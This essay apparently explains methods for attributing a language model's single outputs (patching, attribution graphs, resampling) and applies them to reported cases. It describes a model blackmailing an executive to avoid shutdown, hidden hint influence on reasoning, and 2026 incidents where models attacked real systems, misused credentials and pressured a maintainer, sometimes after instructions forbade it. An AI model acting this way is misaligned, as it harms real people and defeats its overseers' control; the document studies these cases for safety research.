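If patching one component cuts the odds of "reject" against "approve" from 6:1 to 3:1, that component carries some of the default's influence. But each component must be tested in a separate run, and patching can miss a component if another one does the same job. Testing every combination of n components would take 2ⁿ runs.

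A circuit is a set of components that researchers select as responsible for a behaviour. To test it, they let those components work normally and patch all the others. They then compare D, the logit difference between the two answers, with its value when they patch everything and when they patch nothing:

faithfulness = (D_circuit − D_all patched) / (D_none patched − D_all patched)

For "reject" against "approve", D is log(6/1) = 1.79 with nothing patched and log(2/5) = −0.92 with everything patched. If a circuit produces odds of 3 to 1, its D is 1.10 and its faithfulness is 2.01/2.71, or about 0.74.

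The researcher also has to decide how large a circuit to accept. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) introduces s-Trace, which estimates a part of the network, of a size the researcher picks, that approximates the full output. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) produces a single ranking of components that serves for every size. Each training step picks a number k at random, keeps the k highest-scoring components largely intact, mostly patches the rest, and then adjusts the scores to preserve the model's original answer. Each resulting circuit contains all the smaller ones.

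On a benchmark that includes arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, this method scored 5.6 and the runner-up scored 1.95. The score is roughly the average faithfulness across circuit sizes, so circuits that exactly matched the full model at every size would score about 1.

### What a percentage recovered measures

A score of 5.6 can't be a share of the behaviour. The logit difference has no upper limit, and a circuit's can exceed the full model's if the circuit leaves out components that push the other way. A circuit that favoured "reject" over "approve" by 60 to 1 would have a faithfulness of 1.85, but it would poorly explain why the odds were 6 to 1. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that high values at some circuit sizes can hide low ones at others, and that a random ranking scores about 0.25 because any circuit that grows large enough eventually includes everything. They therefore add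 a measure based on how often the circuit ranks the original answer above the alternative.

Even figures below 100 percent depend on what the circuit has to reproduce. The circuit with odds of 3 to 1 has at least three scores:

| Quantity to reproduce | Without the default | Circuit | Full model | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, "reject" minus "approve" | −0.92 | 1.10 | 1.79 | 74% |
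| Probability of "reject", given one of the two | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 81% |
| Which of the two is more probable | "approve" | "reject" | "reject" | 100% |

Only the last row matters for a greedy choice between the two answers, but the second row matters more for a sampled one. The components and our understanding of them are the same in all three rows, so none of the percentages can be the degree to which we have explained the answer. Each percentage measures how well some parts of the network can substitute for the whole in one respect.

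None of them measures how much sampling leaves to chance, either. Even a circuit that reproduced every logit of the loan model would leave a 40 percent chance of an answer other than "reject". Suppose a chatbot prefers one first word to its only serious rival by a logit difference of 10, or odds of about 22,000 to 1, and that the difference is 0 for the comparison input. A small circuit with a faithfulness of 0.5 would recover only half of that difference, but would still favour the word by about 148 to 1. That circuit explains why the chatbot produced the word better than the loan model's perfect circuit explains why it produced "reject".

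### Attribution graphs and their error terms

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes circuits of neurons hard to read. Anthropic's researchers Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace them with features, units that they train to be active rarely and that often match a recognisable concept. They proceed in stages:

1. They train the features to imitate the network's multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks in each layer that process each position separately. Swapping the features in gives a "replacement model".
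2. For one prompt, they add error terms that make up the difference between the features' output and the real blocks' output, and they freeze the attention patterns. This "local replacement model" produces exactly the original logits.
3. They draw a graph of how the prompt's tokens, the features and the error terms add to one another and to the logits.
4. They prune the graph, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20 percent.

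The replacement model without error terms picks the same top token as the original on about half of the test prompts, which exclude prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80 percent confident. With error terms, the match is perfect, but only because the error terms contain whatever the features missed. The match would be perfect even if the features contributed nothing. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the error terms are specific to one input, so the match holds for that input only.

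A better measure is the replacement score, the share of the influence flowing from prompt to logits that passes only through features, not error terms. Anthropic's features scored 0.61, compared with 0.37 for features that write to only one layer. But this score is also flawed, because *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that a graph that keeps all of the MLP neurons scores 1.0. Such a graph has no error terms because it hasn't replaced anything, and it doesn't make the model any easier to understand.

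Two models can produce the same output through different mechanisms, so Ameisen and colleagues also test their graphs by altering features in the original model. When the model adds 36 and 59, one group of features handles the final digits. Reversing the features for the 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the final place. By the same logic, reversing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Tests like these are better evidence of understanding than a percentage because they can show that an account of the mechanism is wrong.

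One attribution graph traces how a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One path runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that favour naming any sport, and another runs from the name to features about basketball. The model gives "basketball" a probability of 65 percent. A graph with no error terms would fully explain that probability, but about a third of samples would still produce another token.

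Many graphs don't specifically explain the sampled token. *CodeCircuit* (2026) traces up to ten candidate tokens that together cover 95 percent of the probability, so in the loan example it would produce the same graph whichever answer was sampled. *ADAG* (2026) scores neurons by their effect on the sum of the leading logits. This is an odd quantity to explain, because a neuron that added 1 to every logit would change the sum without changing any probability.

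### A limit on complete explanations

Suppose researchers wanted an explanation with no gaps at all. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a lower limit on its length. For a system that samples its outputs, they take the thing to be explained to be the probability of every output given the input, not any particular draw. An explanation e is completely faithful if a fixed program can compute those probabilities from it to any desired precision. In a slightly simplified form, the theorem is

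−log₂ Q(y|x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Here Q(y|x) is the model's probability of output y given input x, and ℓ is the length of e in bits. C(y|x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of y given x, the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. The constant c doesn't depend on the model, the input or the output.

The inequality holds because anyone who has e can compute the probabilities and give shorter codes to more probable outputs, so they need only about −log₂ Q(y|x) more bits to specify y. The explanation and the code together form a program that produces y, so their combined length can't be much less than that of the shortest such program.

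This separates the two ways an explanation can fall short. The length ℓ is how long an explanation must be to leave out nothing about the probabilities, and −log₂ Q(y|x) is the number of bits the draw adds. Given a complete explanation of the loan model's probabilities, specifying "reject" takes 0.74 more bits and specifying "approve" takes 3.3. For the chatbot asked to forge a payslip, specifying the exact reply takes about 200 bits, but specifying only that it was a refusal takes less than 0.02.

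Suzuki and Wang conclude that no explanation of a good model of a complicated subject can be both completely faithful and short enough for people to understand, and that regulators should plan accordingly. But a complicated output doesn't always require a long explanation. The 200-token refusals are complicated only because each word is chosen by a coin toss, and the 200 bits from the draw account for that complexity. Under the theorem, an explanation must be long when a model is confident of an output that no short program could produce.

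The theorem also applies only to explanations that get every probability exactly right. Suzuki and Wang leave approximate explanations to future work and recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. The theorem therefore sets no minimum length for an explanation of why the chatbot refused, or for an explanation that puts the loan model's chance of "reject" at about 0.6.

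## What rerunning the model can show

Anyone who can run the loan model can estimate its chance of "reject" without looking inside it, by submitting the same application many times and counting the rejections. If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, or takes dozens of actions as an agent, an investigator can also restart a recorded run partway through and see how often it reaches the same result. Investigators can use this method, called resampling, to find out which steps of a long run affected its result.

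### Cutting a run and continuing it

1. Record a complete run and choose a step in it.
2. Cut the run just before that step, keeping everything earlier as it was.
3. Put back the original step or a replacement, and continue many times with fresh random numbers.
4. Compare how often each outcome follows.

To rerun a text-only model from partway through its output, an investigator has to restore only the text up to that point, because the probabilities of the next token depend only on that text. If the model is an agent that issues refunds, the investigator also has to restore the database to its state at that point.

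The rates are only estimates. If an outcome has probability p, its share of n continuations has a standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

When an output has a probability of 0.5, the standard error of its estimated probability is 0.22 with 5 reruns and 0.05 with 100. If someone runs the loan model five times with the default and five times without it, and the true difference in the chance of "reject" is 0.40, the standard error of the estimated difference is 0.28. In about one in seven such comparisons, the application with the default would get no more rejections than the one without. With 100 reruns of each, the standard error falls to 0.06.

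The result also depends on what the investigator compares the step with. In the earlier two-stage sampler, the chance of "reject" is 0.60 at the start, 0.70 once the sampler has picked the default as its reason and 0.20 once it has picked the rest of the application. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measures a step by its advantage, which is the chance of the outcome just after the step minus the chance just before it. Picking the default has an advantage of 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10, but compared with picking the other reason, it raises the chance of "reject" by 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. The advantage is small because the sampler picks the default 80 percent of the time anyway. For the same reason, as Du and colleagues point out, a logically necessary step can have an advantage of zero if the model nearly always gets that step right.

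Du and colleagues ran 50 continuations from every step of small models' solutions to mathematics problems. In one solution, the model wrote twice that it might have made an error. The first remark, about how it had set up the problem, had no effect. The second, about the coordinates of one point, raised the chance of its eventual answer from about 52 to 94 percent. Such influential steps were rare. When the smallest model ran without its extended reasoning mode, only about 2 percent of steps changed the chance by more than 10 points. Language models did badly at finding influential steps by reading the solutions, so how important a step sounds is evidently a poor guide to its effect. The best of them reached only a ninth of the score that noise in the measurements allowed.

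### Sentences about survival

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used resampling to test an explanation that models seem to give of their own actions. In its scenario, a model plays Alex, an assistant that handles a company's email. The emails reveal that an executive called Kyle will wipe Alex at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. Models sometimes threaten to expose the affair, after reasoning that includes sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." Such sentences suggest that the models blackmail Kyle in order to survive.

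The researchers took four open reasoning models and collected 20 runs from each that ended in blackmail. For each sentence of the reasoning, they ran 100 continuations. Another language model sorted the results into six outcomes, from explicit blackmail to acceptance of the shutdown. They then calculated

importance(S) = D[p(A′ | T differs from S) ‖ p(A)]

Here p(A) is the distribution of outcomes with sentence S in place. The other distribution covers continuations in which the model wrote a sentence T with a different meaning at that point. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

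D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) log(P(a) / Q(a))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the distributions match. Removing the default from the loan application gives a divergence of 0.2 log(0.2/0.6) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.58.

By this formula, all kinds of sentences seemed about equally important. The trouble was that a model often writes a deleted idea again a few sentences later. To measure this, the researchers deleted a sentence, resampled, and looked for the closest match in the new text. If it was close enough, they cut the run there and repeated the process. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds its idea survives. Their second formula uses only continuations from which the idea has disappeared completely:

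importance++(S) = D[p(A′ | neither T nor any later sentence resembles S) ‖ p(A)]

Sentences about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance by the second formula was only about 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a change of about 2 to 4 percentage points if half of the continuations ended in blackmail. Sentences that formed a plan, such as one proposing to email Kyle about the affair, were more important.

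Du and colleagues object that this divergence doesn't show whether a sentence made an outcome more or less likely, and that shifts among irrelevant outcomes can inflate it. Neither problem undermines the result for self-preservation, because a divergence near zero leaves little room for a large shift of any kind. The result for plans is less secure, because the second formula selects continuations by what the model wrote later. A continuation that never mentions a plan to blackmail Kyle is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever effect the original sentence had.

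The near-zero result shows that writing "My primary goal is survival" did little to cause the blackmail. The threat of shutdown may still have mattered, since the emails about it stayed in the prompt throughout. Macar and colleagues accept that what a model writes may not match what goes on inside it, and call their findings suggestive.

They also found that the source of a replacement sentence matters. When they inserted handwritten expressions of doubt or ethical concern, the rate of blackmail hardly changed. When they inserted sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had produced at that point in other continuations, the rate changed much more, and for some targets blackmail stopped. The handwritten sentences fitted badly with the surrounding text, and the models often ignored or quickly overrode them. If an investigator edits a run by hand and sees no effect, the reason may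 be only that the edit didn't fit the text around it.

### A hint that the reasoning never mentions

A model can also be influenced by something it doesn't mention in its reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They ran each version 100 times and kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each of these, they found one run that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

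They then copied the first sentence of that run's reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. The researchers call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often precedes second thoughts, appeared 30 percent less often in runs with a hint.

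Part of the rise would have happened without any hint, because as a run approaches its answer, its text makes that answer more and more likely, whatever first led the run towards it. Isolating the hint's contribution would require comparing these runs with unhinted ones that reached the same wrong answer. But the experiment does show that the reasoning affected the answer, since once the text was in place, the model tended to reach the hinted answer even with the hint removed.

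Two other studies seem to disagree. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) finds that reasoning typically shifts abruptly, often within a single step, from provisional guesses to a stable, confident answer, and that later steps leave the answer's probability unchanged. Du and colleagues tested a small model on moral questions with and without a misleading cue. At least one step clearly changed the chance of the final answer in 58 percent of responses without the cue, but in only 15 percent with it. In their example with the cue, the answer was almost certain from the start.

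Macar and colleagues probably got a different result from Du and colleagues because they removed the hint for the reruns, so any influence had to come through the copied text. Du and colleagues left the hint in the prompt, where it could settle the answer before the model wrote any reasoning. Both results can be true of the same run, since a hint can fix the answer directly and also bias the reasoning that follows.

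In another experiment, closer to the loan example, Macar and colleagues had a model decide whether to interview job applicants whose résumés differed only in names that suggested sex and ethnicity. Such biases almost never appear in models' written reasoning. Resampling showed that calling a candidate overqualified made rejection more likely. In a comparison of Black women with White men, the name affected how often the model wrote such sentences, and differences in what it wrote accounted for an average of 77.5 percent of the gap in its decisions. Checking only which sentences accompany rejections would have been misleading. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99 percent of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already settled the decision.

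### A repair or a lucky second try

Suppose a clerk corrects a typing error in a rejected loan application and resubmits it, but the error had no effect on the model's output probabilities. If each attempt has a 40 percent chance of producing a different answer, three attempts have a 78 percent chance of producing at least one, so even an irrelevant correction would usually appear to work.

Developers who debug AI agents face the same problem. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, collected 536 failed runs in which groups of agents worked together on web tasks. Starting again, with up to three attempts, succeeded in 6.9 percent of cases. Asking the agents to reflect on their failed answer succeeded in 4.3 percent, and giving them another model's criticism succeeded in 3.7 percent. A developer who tried only the last two methods might have credited the feedback with every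 success.

Reruns also turned successes into failures, with 39 of 54 successful runs failing at least once in three repetitions. This happened even at temperature 0, partly because the web services the agents used didn't always respond in the same way. In one supposed repair, the task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve. The agents never found the weather data, but on a rerun they guessed 30 percent from general patterns, and the automatic checker accepted the guess.

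Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, deal with lucky second tries by adding a placebo. Their agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issue refunds, handle product recalls and send emails. The simulation is deterministic, so the software can restore its exact state before any action. A second model, the diagnoser, reads a failed run and names one step and one replacement action. The software carries out that action, and the original agent continues five times. The software then does the same with the agent's original action at the same step. The score is

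causal repair = (success rate after the replacement) − (success rate after the original action)

The second rate is the placebo. It captures how often the agent would have succeeded simply by getting another chance from that point.

The researchers used 62 failures that were unlikely to be reversed by luck. The agent had failed the task in at least two of three further attempts, and had succeeded at most once in five when the researchers replayed its own action at its first irreversible step. The best of 13 diagnosers, Grok 4.7, succeeded in 55.8 percent of continuations and scored 51.3 percentage points above the placebo (95 percent confidence interval 40 to 63). No difference between diagnosers remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is uncertain, but all 13 clearly beat the placebo.

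The need for the placebo is clearest when there is no diagnosis. When Canale and Soulis picked steps at random and replayed the agent's own actions, the agents succeeded 27.7 percent of the time, although nobody had corrected anything. Random replay scored −0.6 with the placebo, but without it a worthless diagnoser could have claimed to repair more than a quarter of the failures.

Individual cases are much noisier than the average. In one run, an agent had failed to send a customer a complete email. Nine diagnosers rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded at least four times out of five, compared with one in five for the placebo. Two others made the agent look up an order at step 34, which gave three successes in five, compared with none in five for the placebo. This second difference could be chance, because if the two actions were equally good, all three successes would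 come from the same action one time in six.

A successful repair may not reveal the original mistake. Canale and Soulis imagine an agent that skips a policy document at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy at step 5 could repair the run, and so could correcting the refund at step 40. Rerunning can show that both changes work, but not which step to blame. This may not matter to someone who wants the refund paid correctly, but skipping the policy better explains why the agent went wrong, even if correcting the refund works more often.

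### Training a model to report its influences

Few users can rerun a commercial model hundreds of times. *Did the Model Use That?* uses reruns during training instead, so that the model's single answer can report what influenced it. The labels come from a simple rule. A user suggests an answer, and the model gives that answer. The researchers then ask the question four more times without the suggestion:

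- If at most one of the four answers matches the suggestion, they label the suggestion influential.
- If three or four match, they label it non-influential.
- If two match, they discard the case.

They also label a suggestion non-influential if the model doesn't adopt it in the first place.

We can apply this rule to the loan model by treating the default as information pointing to "reject". Without the default, each rerun has a 0.20 chance of "reject". Of 600 rejections, the rule would label the default influential in about 491 and non-influential in 16, and it would discard the other 93. But the default had the same effect on the probabilities in all 600, so the three groups differ only by chance in the reruns. Under the fixed-noise methods tabulated earlier, a third of the 491 applications would have been rejected even without the default. For those, the trained model's added sentence,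 "I would not have given this answer without it", would be false.

The actual questions were less ambiguous. The researchers checked the rule by sampling eight answers with each suggestion and eight without. When the untrained model's answer had counted as influenced, the suggestion raised the rate of that answer by 0.82 on average. Tian and Pearl's lower bound implies that at least about 82 percent of such answers depended on the suggestion. The added sentence is therefore usually true in these tests, because most of the probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

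Before training, models were poor at reporting what influenced their answers. The researchers scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of how often a model credits information that influenced its answer and how often it leaves out information that didn't. Guessing scores 0.50, and eleven leading commercial models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on user suggestions. Most of these models rarely credited a suggestion that had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini credited 71 percent of influential suggestions, but also 65 percent of those that made no difference.

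The researchers kept each open model's reasoning and answer, replaced its closing statement with one that matched the label, and trained the model on the result. This raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.86, and three other open models reached 0.85 to 0.90. Training with shuffled labels left the score at 0.50, so the models had learned more than the format. Training Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influence in its reasoning gave the reasoning a score of 0.74 but left the final statement at 0.50.

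A cruder rule, which attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two match, does almost as well overall, but it cannot distinguish a model that followed the user from one that would have given the same answer anyway. On answers that agreed with the suggestion, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77. The skill transferred only partly to new kinds of information. When the answer came from a note in the system prompt, the score rose only from 0.62 to 0.63.

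### Other runs and this one

All these rates come from runs other than the one we want to explain. Suppose replacing an agent's twelfth action raises its success rate from 10 to 60 percent. The original action then made failure more likely, but that doesn't show it caused the failure in this run, because 40 percent of runs still fail after the replacement and this one might have too.

One reply is that for a chance process there may be nothing more to know. On Beckers's account, changing a step means drawing all the later tokens again, so the 60 percent that resampling measures is the complete answer to what this run would have done, not just indirect evidence about it. A fixed-noise counterfactual would give a definite answer, but only to someone who saved the random numbers, because *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that the token a model drew isn't enough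 to recover them.

We should accept this reply only if the reruns include everything the run itself contains. *Did the Model Use That?* examined 50 cases in which the trained model credited information that the label called non-influential. In 48, the model would usually have given the same answer without that information, but in two of these, its reasoning on that occasion did defer to it. In one, the model didn't recognise the phrase "Quality Vandal" and followed a search result. Reruns from the start of the question missed this because the model usually knew the answer. A rerun that kept the reasoning up to the point where the model followed the search result, but removed the result, would probably have revealed it.

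The evidence from agents also favours a later cut, where the rerun shares more of the original's history and so better represents that particular run. When Luan and colleagues restarted failed tasks from the beginning, the same failure recurred in 68 percent of attempts. When they kept the recorded run up to the step where it went wrong, the failure recurred in 81 percent. The increase was about 10 points when they could keep only two or three steps and 26 points when they could keep nine or more.

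With the two-stage sampler, we can follow this through to the end. The table shows how the chance of the answer that actually occurred changes during a run:

| What happened | At the start | After the reason | After the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the default, drew "reject" | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Picked the rest, drew "reject" | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Picked the default, drew "refer" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |
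| Picked the rest, drew "approve" | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 |

The advantages in each row add up to 1 minus the chance at the start, as they do in a run of any length. Resampling from every step therefore divides among the steps exactly what the prompt left to chance. It also distinguishes the two kinds of rejection, which an attribution to the prompt cannot do. In the first row, rejection became more likely when the model picked the default. In the second, rejection became much less likely when the model picked the rest of the application, but the model still drew "reject".

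Resampling can't explain why any draw went as it did. In the first row, the last 0.30 comes from the final draw, and no cut before that draw can account for it. For the original loan model, which answers with a single token, the whole 0.40 comes from one draw. Rerunning that model only estimates probabilities it has already computed.

Some of the findings support the reply that there is no further fact of the kind people want. On one of Luan and colleagues' tasks, three reruns had identical recorded histories but produced three different wrong answers. Since the temperature was 0, something on the server presumably caused the difference, but it had nothing to do with the task. The hint experiment also supports this reply, because the rise was gradual and there was no single sentence at which the hint took effect.

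The objection is weak when little randomness remains after the step being replaced. In Canale and Soulis's tests, diagnosers chose to replace the agent's final action 117 times. Repeating the original action always reproduces the failure, since the simulation is deterministic and the agent has nothing left to do. The replacement succeeded in 90 percent of continuations. The diagnosers had picked easy cases, in which only one action was missing at the end, but the failure in those runs plainly depended on the final action.

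## How investigators explained single harmful runs

In 2026 Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, each had to explain runs in which a model attacked real people or organisations. All the runs were cybersecurity exercises, in which a model tries to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. Anthropic investigated three of the incidents in depth:

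- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used one system's leaked credentials to enter a company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the exercise's fictional target, which had nearly the same name, and downloaded and altered its users' data.
- An unreleased research model lost contact with its target, broke into an unrelated system, and stopped when it recognised a real company.

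The Institute's incident happened in July, during tests that deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer rejected the code, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the Institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

### Anthropic's two explanations

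On July 30 Anthropic said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It based this on the models' written reasoning, in which they regularly called the real internet a simulation. The Institute was more cautious about its own incident. In August its researchers were not yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

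In September Anthropic withdrew its explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about beliefs based only on what the models had said. It now blamed biased reasoning, in which the models read evidence selectively to justify what they were doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

The main reason for the change was a set of reruns with edited evidence. If a belief that the environment was simulated explained the attacks, signs that the internet was real should have made attacks rarer. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from two points, one before it had done anything harmful and one just before it decided to publish the package. Anthropic restarted Opus 4.7 from a point during the model's attack on the real company.

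| Model and starting point | Edit | Reruns in which the model acted against the target or left the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, before any harm | none, signs of reality or signs of simulation | 74–89% |
| Mythos 5, before settling on the plan | none, signs of reality or signs of simulation | about 45% in each case |
| Mythos 5 | plain notice that the host is on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
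| Opus 4.7 | none | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | banner forbidding access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | operator's note forbidding access | 0% |

When signs that the target was real appeared just before Mythos 5 settled on its plan, the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but its actions hardly changed. The July explanation was still partly right, because the plain notice did stop the upload by the original route. In 22 percent of the reruns with that notice, the model then looked for a simulated way to upload the package, which would have been pointless if it made no difference whether the target was real. The results are consistent with a model that goes ahead as long as it can still describe the target as simulated in its reasoning.

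The July explanation fitted Opus 4.7 badly from the start. The model's reasoning plainly described the website as real. When Anthropic asked, the model said in 89 percent of answers that the company was real and in 75 percent that it was itself authorised. Unsurprisingly, then, further proof of the company's existence had no effect, while a ban on access had a large one.

Some of the evidence of bias in Mythos 5 comes from the recorded run. Anthropic showed each output from that run to separate copies of the model, without the surrounding context, and they judged 79 percent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the run, the model treated only 1 percent that way, described 72 percent as part of the simulation, and ignored the question for the rest. So the context changed how the model read the evidence, but this doesn't show that the misreading caused the attack.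 The model could have misread the evidence because it was already attacking.

Anthropic found some support for that order of events. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90 percent of reruns when the context ended with a reminder of which systems were in scope, but in only 40 percent when three of the model's own turns followed the reminder. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that this "momentum effect" also contributed to the biased reasoning. When asked at different points in the run, the model acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to about 88 percent of answers shortly after settling on its plan, and in about 15 percent some 180 actions later.

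Such answers are an unreliable measure, though. In the reruns that started before the model settled on its plan, it acknowledged possible effects only 10 percent of the time when given no added evidence. Tools for reading the model's activations also found weak signs of doubts it never wrote down, but Anthropic considers these signs inconclusive.

Recklessness is a less informative explanation. Saying that a model kept attacking because it tends to keep going adds little until we know what triggers that tendency and what stops it. The edits are useful mainly because they begin to show this.

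### From rates to the recorded run

Most of these results describe what the models tend to do. We can also use Tian and Pearl's bounds to calculate, from the attack rates with and without an edit, the minimum and maximum probability that the edit would have prevented the recorded attack.

For Opus 4.7, the banner cut the rate from 69 to 23 percent, so there is at least a two-thirds chance that it would have kept an attacking run away from the company altogether. The rate of more aggressive actions, such as altering data or trying to get around a login, fell from 20.8 to 2.1 percent, so the chance that the banner would have prevented them in a run that took them is at least 90 percent. The operator's note cut the rate to zero. If the true rate is zero, the note would have prevented every attack, including the recorded one, however the sampler works. The percentages fit 48 reruns per condition,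 and zero in 48 is compatible with a true rate of up to 6 percent. At that rate, the chance that the note would have prevented the attack is still at least 91 percent.

An edit that doesn't change the rate is harder to interpret. Mythos 5 left the sandbox in about 45 percent of reruns with or without signs of reality, so the bounds run from 0 to 1, as they did for "refer" in the loan example. Signs of reality might have made no difference to any run, or they might have prevented the attacks that would otherwise have happened and caused an equal number in other runs. The second possibility is far-fetched, but the rates alone don't exclude it. Anthropic can say that such signs don't lower the model's tendency to attack, but it needs a further assumption to say that they wouldn't have changed the recorded run.

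All this assumes that the reruns recreate the original situation. Anthropic warns that its edits and simulated tool responses can't recreate it perfectly, and that reruns from a late point may misbehave partly because the transcript already contains misbehaviour. It also used language models to classify the results, and trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate. The single rates depend heavily on what counts as going ahead. In a separate one-turn test from the point where Mythos 5 was about to settle on its plan, it went ahead about 77 percent of the time, rather than 45.

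### The lucky stop

The research model spent hundreds of actions attacking systems that it described as part of the exercise. At action 1,238 it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it. When Anthropic restarted the model at that point and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5 percent of reruns. Anthropic concluded that the stop may have been luck, although the obvious explanation is that the model stopped because it realised the target was real.

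As the paresis case showed, a low rate doesn't refute the obvious explanation. We need to know how often the model would have stopped at the same point, with the same history, if it had not identified the company as real. If that rate is also 5.5 percent, we have no reason to think that identification explains why it stopped. If it is zero, the model would not have stopped without it.

Anthropic's closest test replaced the company's name with a fictitious one and made other identifying details look fake. The model then never backed off. This supports the obvious explanation, but a fake name both removes a reason to think the target is real and adds a reason to think it is simulated. A better control would remove the name and put nothing informative in its place. The number of reruns also matters. If the model backed off in none of 200 reruns, for example, its true rate of backing off could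 still be 1.5 percent, and the chance that the recorded stop depended on the real name could then be as low as 73 percent.

The 5.5 percent also doesn't seem to measure the effect of the model realising that the company was real. The reruns kept the company's name in the context, but the model had to write its reasoning again and may often have failed to reach that conclusion. Anthropic tested the conclusion's effect more directly by writing the beginning of the model's reasoning for it.

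| Text placed at the start of the reasoning | Reruns in which the model backed off |
|---|---|
| none | 5.5% |
| a neutral statement | 14% |
| a statement that the situation is real | 100% |
| a statement that the internet is simulated | 0% |

The neutral statement serves as a placebo, like the replayed action in Canale and Soulis's tests. It raised the rate of backing off from 5.5 to 14 percent, so 14 percent is the fair baseline for the 100 percent rate after the statement about reality. By Tian and Pearl's formula, a run that backed off after the statement about reality had an 86 percent chance of not backing off after the neutral one.

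If the model's own realisation that the company was real works as well as the inserted statement, it explains the stop very well, because the stop almost always follows. Luck affected the earlier step, whether the model realised this at all. The same name was present in all the reruns, but in most of them the model presumably didn't draw that conclusion, so we have only a weak explanation of why it did in the recorded run.

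That "if" is a gap, since a blunt statement written by researchers may have more effect than a conclusion the model reaches in passing. To close it, an investigator could sort the unedited reruns by whether the model wrote that the company was real, then compare how often the model stopped in each group. There is some reason to expect a weaker link in these reruns. When Anthropic asked the model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real, it answered no 225 times out of 300. In 210 of those cases it carried on anyway, usually by arguing that the targets were simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do.

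The explanation also depends on whether we are asking why the model stopped at that moment or why it stopped at all. Anthropic points out that a small chance of stopping can add up if each decision is fairly independent of the last. If the model had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions 43 percent of the time and within 500 actions 94 percent of the time. In a run of 500 actions, a stop would then be nearly certain, and only its timing would be due to chance. But if the decisions are strongly correlated, most runs might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

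The investigation explains the start of the attack better than the end. Anthropic restarted the model near the point where it lost its original target, with new instructions that let it end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model gave up within four turns every time. So the original run would very probably have been harmless if its instructions had included this option.

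### The Institute's replications

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) is a study for the Institute of the attack on the software maintainer. During a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its work so far and continues from it. The researchers produced such a summary for the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. Each continuation had up to 50 turns and used simulated responses in place of the internet. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer.

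With about four or more clarifications, most Mythos 5 runs included a statement that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet the model continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

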